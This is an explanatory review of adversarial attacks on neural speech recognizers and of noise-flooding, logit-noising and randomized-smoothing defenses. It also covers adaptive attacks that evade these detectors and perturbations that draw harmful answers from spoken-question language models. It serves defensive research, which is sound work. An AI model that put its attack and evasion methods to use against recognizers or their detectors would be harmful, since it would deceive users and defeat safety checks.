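# Noise flooding and randomized smoothing for adversarially robust speech recognition

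## How speech recognizers are attacked and why random noise might help

Automatic speech recognition converts recorded speech into text. Today's recognizers are neural networks, and like other neural networks, they can be fooled by small, deliberate changes to their input. Someone who knows a recognizer's internals can compute a very quiet signal, called an adversarial perturbation, and add it to a recording so that the recognizer transcribes something the speaker didn't say, while a human listener notices little or nothing. In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) picked ten wrong phrases for each of 100 recordings and found perturbations that produced every one of them.

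Noise flooding and randomized smoothing are related defenses that add random noise to a recording before transcription. Noise flooding adds the noise, often within one frequency band, either to check whether the transcript changes or to mask the attacker's perturbation. Randomized smoothing runs the recognizer on many noisy copies of the same recording and combines the outputs. It isn't obvious that either defense should work, since noise also makes speech harder to transcribe.

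### From a recording to words

A digital recording is a list of numbers, called samples, that each give the height of the sound wave at one instant. The recognizers discussed here use 16,000 samples per second (16 kHz), so ten seconds of speech is a list of 160,000 numbers, written x. Carlini and Wagner treat each sample as a 16-bit integer. A common alternative rescales the samples to lie between −1 and 1, and all figures below use that scale.

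Recognizers usually start by cutting the raw list of audio samples into short overlapping windows and measuring how much energy each window holds at each frequency. This gives a picture of the sound called a spectrogram. The later steps depend on the type of recognizer.

DeepSpeech2, which Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues built at Baidu (*Deep Speech 2*, 2015), scores characters. In the version that *Analyzing Hidden Representations in End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2017) examines, a 20-millisecond window moves along the recording in steps of 10 milliseconds, and each window yields 161 frequency measurements. At each time step the network outputs a probability for each of 29 symbols: the 26 letters, the space, the apostrophe and a "blank". There are far more time steps than letters, so the model uses a rule from its training method, connectionist temporal classification (CTC),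 which merges any symbol that repeats without a break and then deletes the blanks. If "–" stands for the blank, the sequence c c – a a t t becomes "cat". A blank between two identical letters keeps them from merging, so l l – l becomes "ll", while l l l becomes "l". Many sequences reduce to the same phrase, and the phrase's probability is the sum of their probabilities.

Whisper is a family of speech recognition models that OpenAI trained on 680,000 hours of audio (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022, *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*). Each is a Transformer, the network design behind most current language models. The encoder turns the spectrogram into an internal representation h, and the decoder outputs the transcript one token at a time, where a token is a word or fragment of a word. The decoder chooses each token yᵢ using the probability P(yᵢ | y₁ … yᵢ₋₁, h),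 which depends on both the sound and the tokens already written, so one wrong token can cause more errors later. The decoder stops when it outputs a special end token, which an attacker can exploit. Wong and Shen (2025), in *Whisper Smarter, not Harder*, trained a snippet of sound well under a second long to make the end token come first. Adding the snippet to the start of other recordings left over 93% of the transcripts empty, though they tried it on only two small English models.

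These two designs are seven years apart, and much of the work on noise defenses used the older one. In *Hearing the Unspoken*, Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026) place a third recognizer, Wav2Vec 2.0, between them and warn that a vulnerability found in one generation may not carry over to the next. A defense that works on one generation may also fail on the next.

The usual score is the word error rate (WER), which is the number of word substitutions, insertions and deletions needed to turn the transcript into the reference, divided by the number of words in the reference. If the speaker said "turn the kitchen lights off" and the recognizer returned "turn a kitchen light off now", two words are wrong and one is extra, so the WER is three edits over five words, or 60%. Extra words can push the score past 100%. If "call home" comes back as "cold foam on the road", the WER is five edits over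 two words, or 250%. Only some authors cap the score at 100%, so very high figures from different papers may not be comparable. WER also counts harmless differences in spelling and format as errors. Radford and colleagues found that standardizing the text first cut WER by up to half on several datasets.

### How large a perturbation is

An attacker who adds a perturbation δ to the recording x gives the recognizer x + δ. There are two common ways to state its size. The L∞ norm, ‖δ‖∞, is the largest change to any single sample. The L2 norm, ‖δ‖₂, is the square root of the sum of all the squared changes, so it reflects the total energy of the perturbation. Neither takes account of how loud the speech is, which is why audio researchers prefer the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), in decibels:

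SNR = 20 · log₁₀(‖x‖₂ / ‖δ‖₂)

A higher SNR means a quieter attack. This is easy to get backwards, because a "40 dB attack" sounds as though it should be more violent than a "20 dB attack", and it is ten times smaller. Every 20 dB is a factor of ten in the norm, and every 6 dB is roughly a factor of two. (Carlini and Wagner use a different scale, which compares the loudest sample of the perturbation with the loudest sample of the speech and comes out negative. Their average of −31 dB is not an SNR of 31 dB, though the two are of the same order.)

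A 10-second recording at 16 kHz has n = 160,000 samples. If the defender adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ = 0.02 to each sample, the squared noise values average σ², so the norm of the noise is about σ√n = 0.02 × 400 = 8. With so many samples, the norm hardly varies between draws. In *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, Olivier and Raj (2021) report that noise at this level gives most recordings a signal-to-noise ratio of 7 to 11 dB (their text gives σ as 0.2 here, evidently a slip for the 0.02 in their tables). At the midpoint, 9 dB, the norm of the speech is 2.8 times that of the noise, or about 22.5. A perturbation 27 dB below the speech has a norm 22.4 times smaller, or about 1.0.

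| Signal in the 10-second recording | SNR | L2 norm | Typical size per sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | – | 22.5 | 0.056 |
| Defender's noise, σ = 0.02 | 9 dB | 8 | 0.02 |
| Perturbation | 27 dB | 1.0 | 0.0025 |
| Perturbation | 35 dB | 0.4 | 0.001 |

The defender's noise is eight times the size of the 27 dB perturbation and anyone would hear it, but the noisy copies go to the recognizer, so nobody has to listen to them. An L2 figure means little without the recording's length, because at equal loudness a recording four times as long has twice the L2 norm, and so does a perturbation at the same SNR.

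Olivier and Raj suggest that a person would typically struggle to notice a perturbation at an SNR above 20 to 25 dB. Published attacks are mostly around or above that level: Xie and colleagues allow 20 dB, Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026), in *TransferBreaker*, require at least 27 dB, and *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Speech Foundation Models via Hierarchical Stabilization* (2026) uses 30 dB but acknowledges that an overall SNR does not guarantee inaudibility. This is because SNR adds up energy over the whole recording, whereas audibility depends on the sounds around the noise. A faint hiss during a pause can be easier to hear than a stronger one under a loud vowel. Carlini and Wagner thought their perturbations were nearly inaudible, but a year later Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*,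 wrote that people could easily identify the targeted perturbations of the time. They concealed theirs better by placing the energy where louder sounds mask it.

### Two attacks

An untargeted attack is meant to make the recognizer output any wrong transcript, preferably one with many errors. A targeted attack is meant to produce a particular transcript, such as "OK Google, browse to evil.com", the stock example in this literature. Targeted attacks are harder and generally need somewhat larger perturbations.

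Both kinds of attack use the loss, the number that training reduces by adjusting the network. The loss L(f(x), y) measures how badly the output of the recognizer f on the recording x fits a transcript y. Its gradient with respect to x gives the rate at which the loss changes with each of the recording's 160,000 samples. An attacker uses this gradient to adjust the recording while leaving the network fixed.

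Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard untargeted attack. The attacker sets a size limit ε in advance and repeats one step:

δ ← Π( δ + α · sign ∇L(f(x + δ), y) )

Here y is the correct transcript. The attacker computes the gradient, moves every sample by a small amount α in whichever direction raises the loss, and then applies Π, which shrinks δ back to the limit if it has grown too large. Olivier and Raj use 50 steps. To get ε from an SNR of 27 dB, Nafez and colleagues divide the average power of the speech by 10^(27/10) and take the square root. The result is the most that any sample may change. In the 10-second recording, ε is 0.056 / 22.4, or 0.0025, and changing every sample by ε gives a perturbation with an L2 norm of 1.0, as in the table.

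The Carlini-Wagner (CW) attack is targeted, and it treats size as something to minimize. With t as the transcript the attacker wants, it looks for the δ that minimizes

‖δ‖₂² + c · L(f(x + δ), t)

The first term keeps the perturbation small, the second pulls the transcript toward t, and the constant c sets the balance between them. In the original version, the attacker starts with a high cap on the perturbation's loudness, lowers it each time the attack succeeds, and stops when the search finds no solution. This took about an hour per recording on one graphics card of the time. *There is more than one kind of robustness* (Olivier and Raj, 2022) reports that the unmodified attack had trouble with Whisper because the first token was particularly hard to move toward the target, and that giving this token double weight in the loss helped.

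PGD has a fixed budget, so the relevant measure is the WER it causes at a given SNR. The CW attack has no such limit and, if the attacker tunes it well, nearly always produces the target phrase, so what matters is the SNR it needs to do so. Olivier and Raj measured 27 dB on an undefended DeepSpeech2. A defense that lowers this figure counts as a success because it forces the attacker to be louder.

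All of this assumes a white-box attacker, one who has the recognizer's weights and can compute its gradients. In the tests that matter, the attacker also knows the defense. This assumption is pessimistic but sensible, since a defense that survives such an attacker should survive weaker ones too. It is also more realistic than it sounds, because many organizations take a public model, train it further on their own data and keep the result private. Nafez and colleagues built perturbations on the public models, without querying the private ones, and raised the private models' average WER from 16.4% to 92.6%. They tested four recognizers, including a large recent Whisper model, in Polish, Portuguese and Arabic.

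The attacker in these experiments also edits the digital file directly and has the whole recording. Sound that travels through a room is harder to control. Carlini and Wagner's perturbations failed when played through a loudspeaker, though *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* (2026) describes tests of a later attack with a portable speaker and a laptop microphone. An attacker who interferes with live speech must also act before hearing the words. Even so, Xie and colleagues raised the WER of Wav2Vec 2.0 from about 2% to 35.6% at 20 dB by using a language model to guess what the speaker would say next.

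### Why noise might help

The case for using noise as a defense starts from the fact that recognizers cope with random noise far better than with a perturbation of the same size that an attacker has designed. Olivier and Raj tested both on Whisper, using 75 recordings. The largest model had a WER of 32.6% with white noise at 0 dB, which is as strong as the speech, and 45.3% with PGD perturbations at 35 dB, which are about 56 times smaller in amplitude. All nine Whisper models they tested had a higher WER under this attack than under the white noise.

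A rough calculation shows how this can be. For small changes, the loss changes in proportion to the added signal's component along the gradient. In the 10-second recording, a perturbation of norm 1.0 that points along the gradient has a component of 1.0 in that direction. Gaussian noise spreads evenly over 160,000 directions, so its component along the gradient is typically about σ, or 0.02. The noise is eight times larger overall, but its component along the gradient is fifty times smaller. This calculation is only a rough guide, because real recognizers are not so simple. Carlini and Wagner found that a single large step along the gradient, which ought to be enough if the loss were linear, was not effective for targeted attacks on speech.

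The noise probably works by moving the recording slightly away from the point the attacker designed the perturbation for. By the same arithmetic, it cannot be cancelling the perturbation, since 0.02 does not cancel 1.0. A CW perturbation should be especially fragile to a small shift because the attacker has shrunk it until it only just works. Every character of the target phrase has to come out right, and the shift may be enough to spoil one of them.

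When Carlini and Wagner added a little random noise to their adversarial recordings, the chosen phrase disappeared from the transcripts, while transcripts of ordinary recordings stayed intact at the same noise levels. But an attacker who expects the noise can average over many random draws while building the perturbation. Carlini and Wagner did this, and their attack survived noise at −30 dB on their scale, though the perturbation had to be about 10 dB louder. This evidence suggests that noise makes attacks harder, and for small enough perturbations a theorem also provides a guarantee. The benefit depends on how much noise the recognizer can tolerate, which is limited. Radford and colleagues found that every model they tested, including Whisper, got worse as the noise grew.

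Noise can remove the attacker's phrase without restoring the speaker's words. To detect tampering, a defender only has to see that noise changes a recording's transcript more than it would change an untampered recording's. Detection is enough for a voice assistant, which can refuse a suspicious command. It does little for live captions, because an untargeted attacker wants to leave the viewer without usable text, and refusing to transcribe has the same result. The defender has to recover the right words, which Olivier and Raj call "an entirely different challenge". Enough of the sentence must survive in the noisy transcripts for the defender to reconstruct it, and noise at 9 dB destroys some of it even when nobody has attacked the recording.

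## Detecting a tampered recording by flooding it with noise

One way to detect tampering is to add noise to a recording little by little and see how soon the recognizer's output changes. Rajaratnam and Kalita (2018), in *Noise Flooding for Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples Against Automatic Speech Recognition*, took this idea from a defense for images and built a detector for audio. They tested it on a model that recognizes single words. It has since done less well on sentences.

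### The flooding score

The detector works as follows:

1. Run the recognizer on the recording, note the word it predicts, and set a noise limit ε to zero.
2. Raise ε by a fixed step s.
3. For every sample, draw a random whole number between −ε and ε. To confine the noise to one frequency band, pass it through a filter that removes everything outside the band.
4. Add the noise to the original recording and run the recognizer again.
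5. If the predicted word is still the same and ε is below a maximum, ε_max, go back to step 2. Otherwise stop.

The final value of ε is the flooding score. A low score means that a little noise was enough to change the predicted word, and the detector flags any recording that scores below a threshold. Rajaratnam and Kalita chose the threshold that best separated attacked training clips from benign (unattacked) ones.

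They used a step of 50 on the 16-bit scale, which is about 0.0015 on the scale from −1 to 1. Uniform noise has a standard deviation of ε/√3, so the first step adds noise of about 0.0009 per sample, less than a twentieth of the σ = 0.02 in the earlier example. The search needs at most ⌈ε_max/s⌉ noisy runs of the recognizer, which would be 20 runs if ε_max were 1,000. A smaller step gives a finer score but requires more runs. The score is slightly random because each step draws new noise.

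A recording sampled at 16 kHz holds frequencies up to 8 kHz, which Rajaratnam and Kalita divided into four bands 2 kHz wide. They tried noise in each band as well as unfiltered noise, then combined the five scores either by voting or by training a classifier on them. The best classifier was XGBoost, which builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it.

The recognizer was a small network that classifies clips as one of ten words with about 90% accuracy. The clips came from Speech Commands, Google's collection of one-second recordings. The attack was a genetic algorithm by Alzantot and colleagues, which needs no gradients. It makes many slightly altered copies of a clip, keeps those that the model rates closest to the target word, mixes and alters them again, and repeats. Rajaratnam and Kalita ran it 20 times for each of the 90 pairs of spoken and target words,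 and 1,672 of the 1,800 results fooled the model. They trained the detector on 816 of these and tested it on the other 856, with 900 benign clips in each set.

| Noise | Precision | Recall | Implied false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 89.8% | 93.1% | 10% |
| 0–2 kHz | 88.3% | 94.5% | 12% |
| 2–4 kHz | 88.3% | 92.5% | 12% |
| 4–6 kHz | 86.3% | 92.5% | 14% |
| 6–8 kHz | 82.0% | 91.5% | 19% |
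| All five, XGBoost | 91.8% | 93.5% | 8% |

Recall is the share of attacked clips that the detector flags, and precision is the share of flagged clips that were attacked. The last column is the share of benign clips that the detector flags, which can be calculated from the other two columns and the clip counts. XGBoost flagged 93.5% of the 856 attacked clips, or 800. Its precision was 91.8%, so it flagged about 872 clips in total. The other 72 were benign, which is about 8% of the 900 benign clips.

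Low bands did better than high ones, mostly because they produced fewer false alarms; recall hardly varied. Rajaratnam and Kalita attribute this to most of the information in speech lying at low frequencies. The score depends on the predicted word changing, and in a band that the model hardly uses, the noise may have to be very loud before the prediction changes for any clip, attacked or not. The scores of the two groups would then overlap more. This could outweigh the advantage one might expect from high-band noise, which should disturb the attack and spare the speech because adversarial noise, as they point out, is not confined to any band.

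No single band beat unfiltered noise on F1, which weights precision and recall equally, though the lowest band came within 0.001. The bands were useful only in combination, and even then the best F1, 0.926, was barely above the 0.924 that the same researchers and a colleague had reached by compressing, filtering and otherwise processing the audio and checking whether the predicted word changed.

The attack may also have made detection easy. *Adversarial example devastation and detection on speech recognition system* (Dong, Yan and Wang, 2021) describes the algorithm as a search that ends as soon as the target word ranks first. Like Carlini-Wagner perturbations, the resulting examples barely succeed, so a little noise should undo them.

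### When attacks are rare

About half the test clips were attacked, a far higher share than would be expected in real use. If attackers tampered with one clip in 1,000, a million clips would include 1,000 attacked ones, and the XGBoost detector would catch 935 of them. It would also flag 8% of the 999,000 benign clips, or about 79,900. Only about 1.2% of the roughly 80,900 flagged clips would actually have been attacked.

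In general, if p is the share of clips that are attacked, r the recall and f the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

p·r / (p·r + (1 − p)·f)

When p is small, f matters far more than r. Raising the recall to 100% would leave the figure at about 1.2%, whereas halving the false alarms would nearly double it. For half the alarms to be real, f would have to fall below 0.1%. A test with 900 benign clips is too small to show that a detector is this good, because such a detector would raise less than one false alarm among them on average.

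A rate of 8% may be tolerable if the detector runs only on risky commands, such as payments or unlocking a door, and an alarm only makes the assistant ask the user to confirm, but not if an alarm blocks the command or sends it to a human reviewer.

### From one word to a sentence

A classifier that chooses among ten words usually keeps the right answer when mild noise is added to clear speech. A sentence recognizer's output can change in many more ways, and a single different letter counts as a change, so even an untampered recording may get a very low flooding score.

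Dong and colleagues give an example from DeepSpeech, an open-source recognizer that scores characters much as DeepSpeech2 does. It transcribed a benign recording as "she had her dark suiting greacy wash water all year". After the researchers added slight noise, "her dark suiting" became "yedark sutin", a difference of three word edits in a ten-word transcript. DeepSpeech transcribed the attacked version of the recording as "this is an adversarial example". With noise added, that transcript became a garbled form of the original sentence, with no word of the attacker's phrase left. Since noise changed both transcripts, a detector has to consider how much a transcript changes.

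Their detector therefore adds noise at one fixed strength and compares the transcripts from before and after. It divides the edit distance between them by the length of the first, caps the result at 100%, and flags the recording if this change rate exceeds a threshold. In their tests on three speech collections, a suitable noise level left transcripts of benign recordings 88% to 98% similar to the originals, but those of attacked recordings only 0% to 12% similar. They report detection rates of up to 94%.

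A threshold on how much the transcript changes under noise suits attacks that replace the whole sentence. An attacker who alters one word, such as the payee in a payment command, could stay below it. Noise that removes the false word changes only that word in the transcript, and noise changes the transcripts of untampered recordings by as much.

*DistriBlock* (Pizarro, Kolossa and Fischer, 2023) tested noise flooding on seven sentence recognizers in four languages. It measured performance by AUROC, the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen attacked recording as more suspicious than a randomly chosen benign one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.0. Noise flooding averaged 0.90 against the Carlini-Wagner attack and 0.80 against PGD. It averaged only 0.59 against an untargeted form of the genetic attack, although it had reliably caught genetic attacks on single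 words. The untargeted attack caused a WER of only 18% to 44% on these recognizers, and *DistriBlock* suggests that such attacks are hard to detect because they change the text so little.

They also set thresholds that aimed for at most 1% false alarms while catching at least half the attacks. For targeted attacks, noise flooding met the 1% target on average, with an accuracy of 85%, which implies that it caught about 71% of them. If one recording in 1,000 were an attack, roughly one alarm in 15 would be real. For untargeted attacks, the false alarm rate averaged 44%, which makes the detector useless against them.

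Results on newer recognizers are similar. *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)* (Pizarro, Narasimhan et al., 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.91 for noise flooding on Whisper and 0.70 to 0.73 on an encoder-decoder recognizer with recurrent layers. DistriBlock, which measures the uncertainty in the recognizer's output probabilities and adds no noise, scored 0.94 or more on all of them. Noise flooding is also slow. Its search took 7.36 seconds per recording on a data-center graphics card, compared with 0.08 seconds for the method proposed in *PVP*.

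### Adding the noise to the recognizer's scores

Some defenders add the noise to the mel spectrogram, whose frequency bands follow human hearing, rather than to the waveform. Park, Ji and Kim (2021), in *Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples with Logit Noising*, add it to the logits, the raw scores that the network gives each character at each time step, before the decoder turns them into text.

Park and colleagues noticed that the gap between the highest and second-highest character logits is usually smaller in an attacked recording. The gap clustered around 4 to 6 in 50 attacked recordings, but spread over a wider range, up to 10 and beyond, in 50 benign ones. They conjecture that the attacker's character has the highest logit but the speaker's real character has one almost as high, because the recording must still sound like the original.

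Park and colleagues add Gaussian noise with standard deviation 3 to every logit. The difference between two noise values has a standard deviation of 3√2, or about 4.2, so the noise reverses a gap of 5 between two logits about 12% of the time and a gap of 10 less than 1% of the time. Because a sentence has many time steps, a 12% chance of reversal at each one soon garbles the text. In an example from their conference slides, "good night husband" becomes "goed night usband", while "open the door", from an attacked recording, becomes gibberish.

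The detector decodes the noisy logits four times, compares each result with the original transcript and flags the recording if the average character error rate exceeds 60%. Character error rate is WER counted in letters instead of words. The method reruns only the decoder, so it avoids most of the computation that flooding requires.

On DeepSpeech, logit noising made no mistakes on 500 Carlini-Wagner recordings, 500 from a black-box attack, and the matching benign clips, all fed in as files. The harder test used sound played through a loudspeaker and recorded on a phone in a small room. One of the attacks tested this way comes from *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* (2018) and builds perturbations that keep working despite many different room echoes and background noises. Logit noising missed 7 of 500 such recordings (1.4%) and raised 3 false alarms on 500 benign ones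 (0.6%). A detector that filters the audio missed 98.6% of the same attacks, and one that adds artificial echoes missed 10.6%. For another over-the-air attack, logit noising missed one recording out of only 16.

If 0.6% of clean recordings raised false alarms and one recording in 1,000 were an attack, about one alarm in seven would be real, which is far better than flooding achieved. However, Park and colleagues chose their noise level and threshold using examples of two of the attacks they then tested. The comparison with the filtering detector is also uneven. That detector probably failed because the attacker had prepared for altered sound, whereas no attacker had prepared for noise on the logits.

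### An attacker who expects the noise

None of these speech studies tested noise-based detection against an attacker who knew about it. Rajaratnam and Kalita concede that their results do not show security against more complex attacks. *aaeCAPTCHA* (2022) makes the same criticism of their earlier detector based on audio processing. Park and colleagues leave the question to future work but predict that attacking logit noising would need a great deal of computation.

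That prediction is doubtful. An attacker who has the recognizer's weights can read the logits directly, and could add a term to the loss that rewards a larger gap between each target character's logit and the next highest. This should add little computation to each step, though the perturbation might have to be louder. Against flooding, the attacker can use expectation over transformation, averaging over many noisy copies as Carlini and Wagner did. The perturbation only has to survive until the flooding score reaches the threshold, which the defender must keep low enough for most untampered recordings to pass.

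The most direct evidence comes from images. *The Odds are Odd* (2019) proposed a detector that adds noise to an image many times and checks whether the logits shift toward a different class. It caught 99% of attacks at a false alarm rate of 1%. *Are Odds Really Odd?* (Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran, 2019) then tested two attacks on the detector, with its false alarm rate set at 5%. The first optimized the perturbation over noisy copies of the image, and the detector still caught between 49% and 88% of attacks, depending on the noise level. The second made the logits imitate those of benign images, both with and without noise. The detector caught at most 2.2% of these attacks, so it flagged attacked images less often than benign ones. Retraining the detector on these attacks raised detection to 62.7%, but a new attack aimed at the retrained version lowered it to 1.7%.

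Imitating the logits may be harder with speech, because a sentence recognizer produces a set of them for every time step, whereas an image classifier with ten classes has only ten. *WaveGuard* (2021) includes an adaptive test of a speech detector that compares transcripts before and after altering the audio, but the alterations are not random noise. Nobody appears to have published an adaptive test of noise flooding or logit noising on speech.

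The nearest substitute is a test Pizarro and colleagues ran on their own 2026 detector. The detector compares transcripts from the same recognizer run at three levels of numerical precision. Like flooding, it relies on attacked transcripts being fragile. Against ordinary Carlini-Wagner attacks on German speech, it had an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.94. The researchers then optimized the perturbation for all three precisions together. Every attack succeeded, the AUROC fell to between 0.47 and 0.48, and the perturbations were only about 1 to 2.4 dB louder. Random noise should be harder to prepare for than three fixed settings, so evading flooding might take more effort. But Pizarro and colleagues say all existing detectors share this weakness.

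The detector was harder to evade when it also measured the recognizer's uncertainty at each precision. The attacker could still succeed, but only with perturbations close in strength to the speech, which a listener would easily hear. Their signal-to-noise ratio, averaged over short segments, was −0.5 to 3.6 dB.

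## Choosing what noise to add and where to add it

A defender who wants to recover the speaker's words, which Rajaratnam and Kalita left to future work, has to rely on the transcript of the noisy audio. The noise must therefore disturb the perturbation without ruining the speech. Ideally it would be strong where the attacker has put energy and weak where the recognizer gets its information. But an attacker who computes gradients puts energy into the features that the recognizer uses, so any choice of noise involves a guess about the attack.

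### White noise on the waveform

White Gaussian noise has an independent random value at every sample and the same average power at every frequency. A defender who uses it needs to assume only that the perturbation is small compared with the noise. Its drawback is that it drowns out faint, high-pitched consonants such as "s" and "f" at much lower noise levels than it does vowels, because most of the energy in speech lies at low frequencies.

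Żelasko, Joshi and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems*, tested white noise on DeepSpeech2 and on a Transformer built with the open-source toolkit Espresso. They called the defense randomized smoothing, but they ran the recognizer on only one noisy copy, without voting. Noise at σ = 0.001 had little effect, and σ = 0.1 raised the WER to 70% or more, so they chose σ = 0.01. For the 10-second recording in the earlier example, that gives an SNR of about 15 dB. They also trained versions of both recognizers on noisy recordings. The table gives WERs on 100 recordings, with PGD limited to seven steps and to a maximum change per sample of 0.001 or 0.01.

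| Recognizer and use of noise | No attack | PGD, 0.001 | PGD, 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeech2, none | 10.9% | 46.4% | 97.5% |
| DeepSpeech2, when transcribing | 20.9% | 31.3% | 90.6% |
| DeepSpeech2, in training | 13.2% | 30.1% | 87.5% |
| DeepSpeech2, both | 14.7% | 32.3% | 85.6% |
| Espresso, none | 4.4% | 7.9% | 22.6% |
| Espresso, when transcribing | 11.9% | 11.7% | 33.3% |
| Espresso, in training | 5.6% | 6.1% | 18.1% |
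| Espresso, both | 5.6% | 6.6% | 15.9% |

Adding noise during transcription cut DeepSpeech2's WER by 15 points against the smaller perturbation (about 35 dB in the example recording), but raised it by 10 points when there was no attack. For Espresso without noise training, it only raised the WER, to almost 12% with or without an attack. Training on noise removed most of that increase, but the trained recognizers did about as well against the smaller perturbation when they transcribed without noise. Żelasko and colleagues concluded that the noise was mostly useful in training. Noise during transcription did little for DeepSpeech2 against the larger perturbation, which can be as strong as the defender's noise.

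They also ran the attack by Qin and colleagues, which hides a chosen phrase under louder sounds. On DeepSpeech2, noise raised the WER against the attacker's phrase from 5% to 80% or more, so the attacker mostly failed. On Espresso, noise raised this WER from 4% to only about 25%. The difference may come more from the attack than from the recognizer, because the search on Espresso started from a limit of 0.75 per sample, compared with 0.01 on DeepSpeech2, and produced much louder perturbations. The WER against the true words stayed near 100% on both recognizers, so neither recovered what the speaker had said.

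*Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Hybrid Speech Recognition using Joint Adversarial Fine-tuning* (Joshi, Kataria and colleagues, 2022) tested much weaker noise, σ = 0.001, on a hybrid recognizer. In this type of recognizer, a neural network scores the possible speech sounds in each short stretch of audio, and a separate search turns the scores into words. The noise raised the WER on clean speech only slightly, from 4.5% to 4.7%. Under seven-step PGD, it cut the WER from 25.9% to 10.5% when the attack's limit was 0.001, but raised it slightly, from 63.6% to 65.7%, when the limit was 0.01.

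Two of their results are harder to explain. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a weaker, single-step attack, did more damage with the noise than without it, raising the WER from 7.2% to 10.4% at a limit of 0.001. *Study of Pre-processing Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) describes a similar effect in models that identify speakers, and suggests that the attack and the noise together are too loud. That can hardly be the reason here, since the noise alone added 0.1 points. The noise also seems to have helped an attacker who took 500 steps at a limit of 0.01 get closer to the target phrase, as the WER against that phrase fell from 40.7% to 16.4%. The attacker computed gradients through the defense, and perhaps fresh noise at each step kept the search from getting stuck. At a limit of 0.1 the noise made almost no difference, so this may be an accident of one setting.

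Training on attacks lowered the WER under attack far more than the noise did. Joshi and colleagues placed a denoiser, a network that tries to restore the original recording, in front of the recognizer and trained the denoiser on perturbations that targeted both networks together. With the same weak noise, this cut the WER under the 500-step attack at 0.01 from 101% to 25%, and the attacker's phrase disappeared. The clean WER rose to 5.7%.

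White noise works better on a recognizer that already tolerates it. Olivier and Raj added it to recordings for the base Whisper model, one of the smaller ones, without retraining. At σ = 0.02, the WER under PGD fell from 90.3% to 35.6% at 35 dB and from 80.4% to 21.4% at 40 dB, while the clean WER rose from 3.4% to 9.6%. At σ = 0.03, all three were worse (37.6%, 27.8% and 18.9%, respectively), so beyond some level the added noise causes more errors than it prevents. *SpeechGuard* (Peri, Jayanthi and colleagues, 2024) applied the same one-pass defense to language models that take spoken questions. Noise at only 60 dB cut the success rate of perturbations meant to draw out harmful answers from over 90% to about 8% or less. An attacker who knew of the defense could still evade it, but less often and with more audible perturbations.

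### Noise that follows the masking threshold

If the attacker hides the perturbation under louder sounds, the defender can work out where the hiding places are and put noise there. Mendes and Hogan (2020), in *Defending Against Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples Using Proportional Additive Gaussian Noise*, built such a defense against the attack by Qin and colleagues. It uses the masking threshold θ, the level below which a listener cannot hear a sound at a given frequency, either because louder sounds nearby cover it or because it is too faint to hear even in silence. The defense has four steps:

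1. Cut the recording into overlapping windows of 2,048 samples and compute the amplitude and phase at 1,025 frequencies in each.
2. Compute the threshold θ(s, ν) for each window s and frequency ν, with the same formula that the attacker uses.
3. Draw a random value δ(s, ν) = max(0, N(3kθ, kθ)), where N(μ, σ) is a Gaussian draw with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and k sets the overall strength.
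4. Add δ to the amplitude, leave the phase alone, and pass the result to the recognizer.

The noise is proportional to the threshold, not to the speech itself, although loud speech raises the threshold around it. The noise has a mean of 3kθ and a standard deviation of kθ, so only about one draw in 740 is negative, and the defense makes almost every frequency component louder.

Mendes and Hogan tried many values of k on Lingvo, the recognizer that Qin and colleagues had attacked. With very little noise, Lingvo still returned the attacker's phrase. With somewhat more, it returned no text at all, which gives a WER of 100% against both the attacker's phrase and the speaker's words. It recovered the speaker's words only at still higher noise levels, with log k between −2 and 0. Above 0, the noise began to impair recognition of clean speech too.

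They compared their best setting with MP3 compression and with quantization, which rounds every sample to the nearest multiple of 256 on the 16-bit scale:

| Defense | WER, no attack | WER under attack | WER against the attacker's phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking-threshold noise | 3.1% | 19.4% | 135.3% |
| MP3 compression | 6.4% | 14.6% | 132.4% |
| Quantization | 4.9% | 10.0% | 134.6% |

Noise, MP3 compression and quantization all removed the attacker's phrase. The noise did the least harm to clean speech, but quantization left about half as many errors in attacked recordings. Mendes and Hogan argue that randomness should give their method an advantage, since an attacker who knows of MP3 compression or quantization can prepare for it exactly. They did not test this against an attacker who knew of the noise. Most of what the defense adds is also an average boost of 3kθ, which an attacker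 who knows k can compute in advance, and this weakens their argument.

They concede that an attacker can get around the defense by making the perturbation audible, but count that as a partial success because a listener could then notice it. However, a listener may attribute a faint hiss to a poor microphone, and often nobody is listening.

*Compensating Removed Frequency Components* (2023) also fits the noise to the recording, but it defends against attacks that delete weak frequency components instead of adding a signal. Gaussian noise puts some energy back where the attacker removed it. The defender estimates how much is missing and sets the noise level accordingly.

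Fitting the noise level to the recording can undermine the usual proofs for randomized smoothing, a problem that WER does not measure. These proofs compare noisy copies of the original recording with noisy copies of the attacked one, and they work only if the two groups overlap. If the noise level depends on the recording, the attacker's perturbation changes the noise too. In the 10-second example, noise with σ = 0.02 has a norm of 8, which varies by about 0.014 from draw to draw. If a perturbation makes the defender raise σ by 1%, the norm rises to 8.08, a shift of more than five times that variation, and the two groups hardly overlap.

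Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing*, show that this is a general problem in high dimensions and that several published guarantees for such noise do not hold. Their version restores a guarantee by letting the noise level change only very slowly from one input to the next. According to *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022), this version brought no notable improvement over a fixed noise level. The masking threshold can change sharply from one moment to the next, so it is poorly suited to this method.

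### Noise on the mel spectrogram

The defender can also convert the recording to a mel spectrogram, add noise there, and turn the result back into sound for the recognizer. The conversion itself filters the recording, keeping only the energy in a limited number of frequency bands, narrow at low pitches and wide at high ones, and discarding the phase and finer detail. Speech remains intelligible, but a perturbation may depend on the lost detail.

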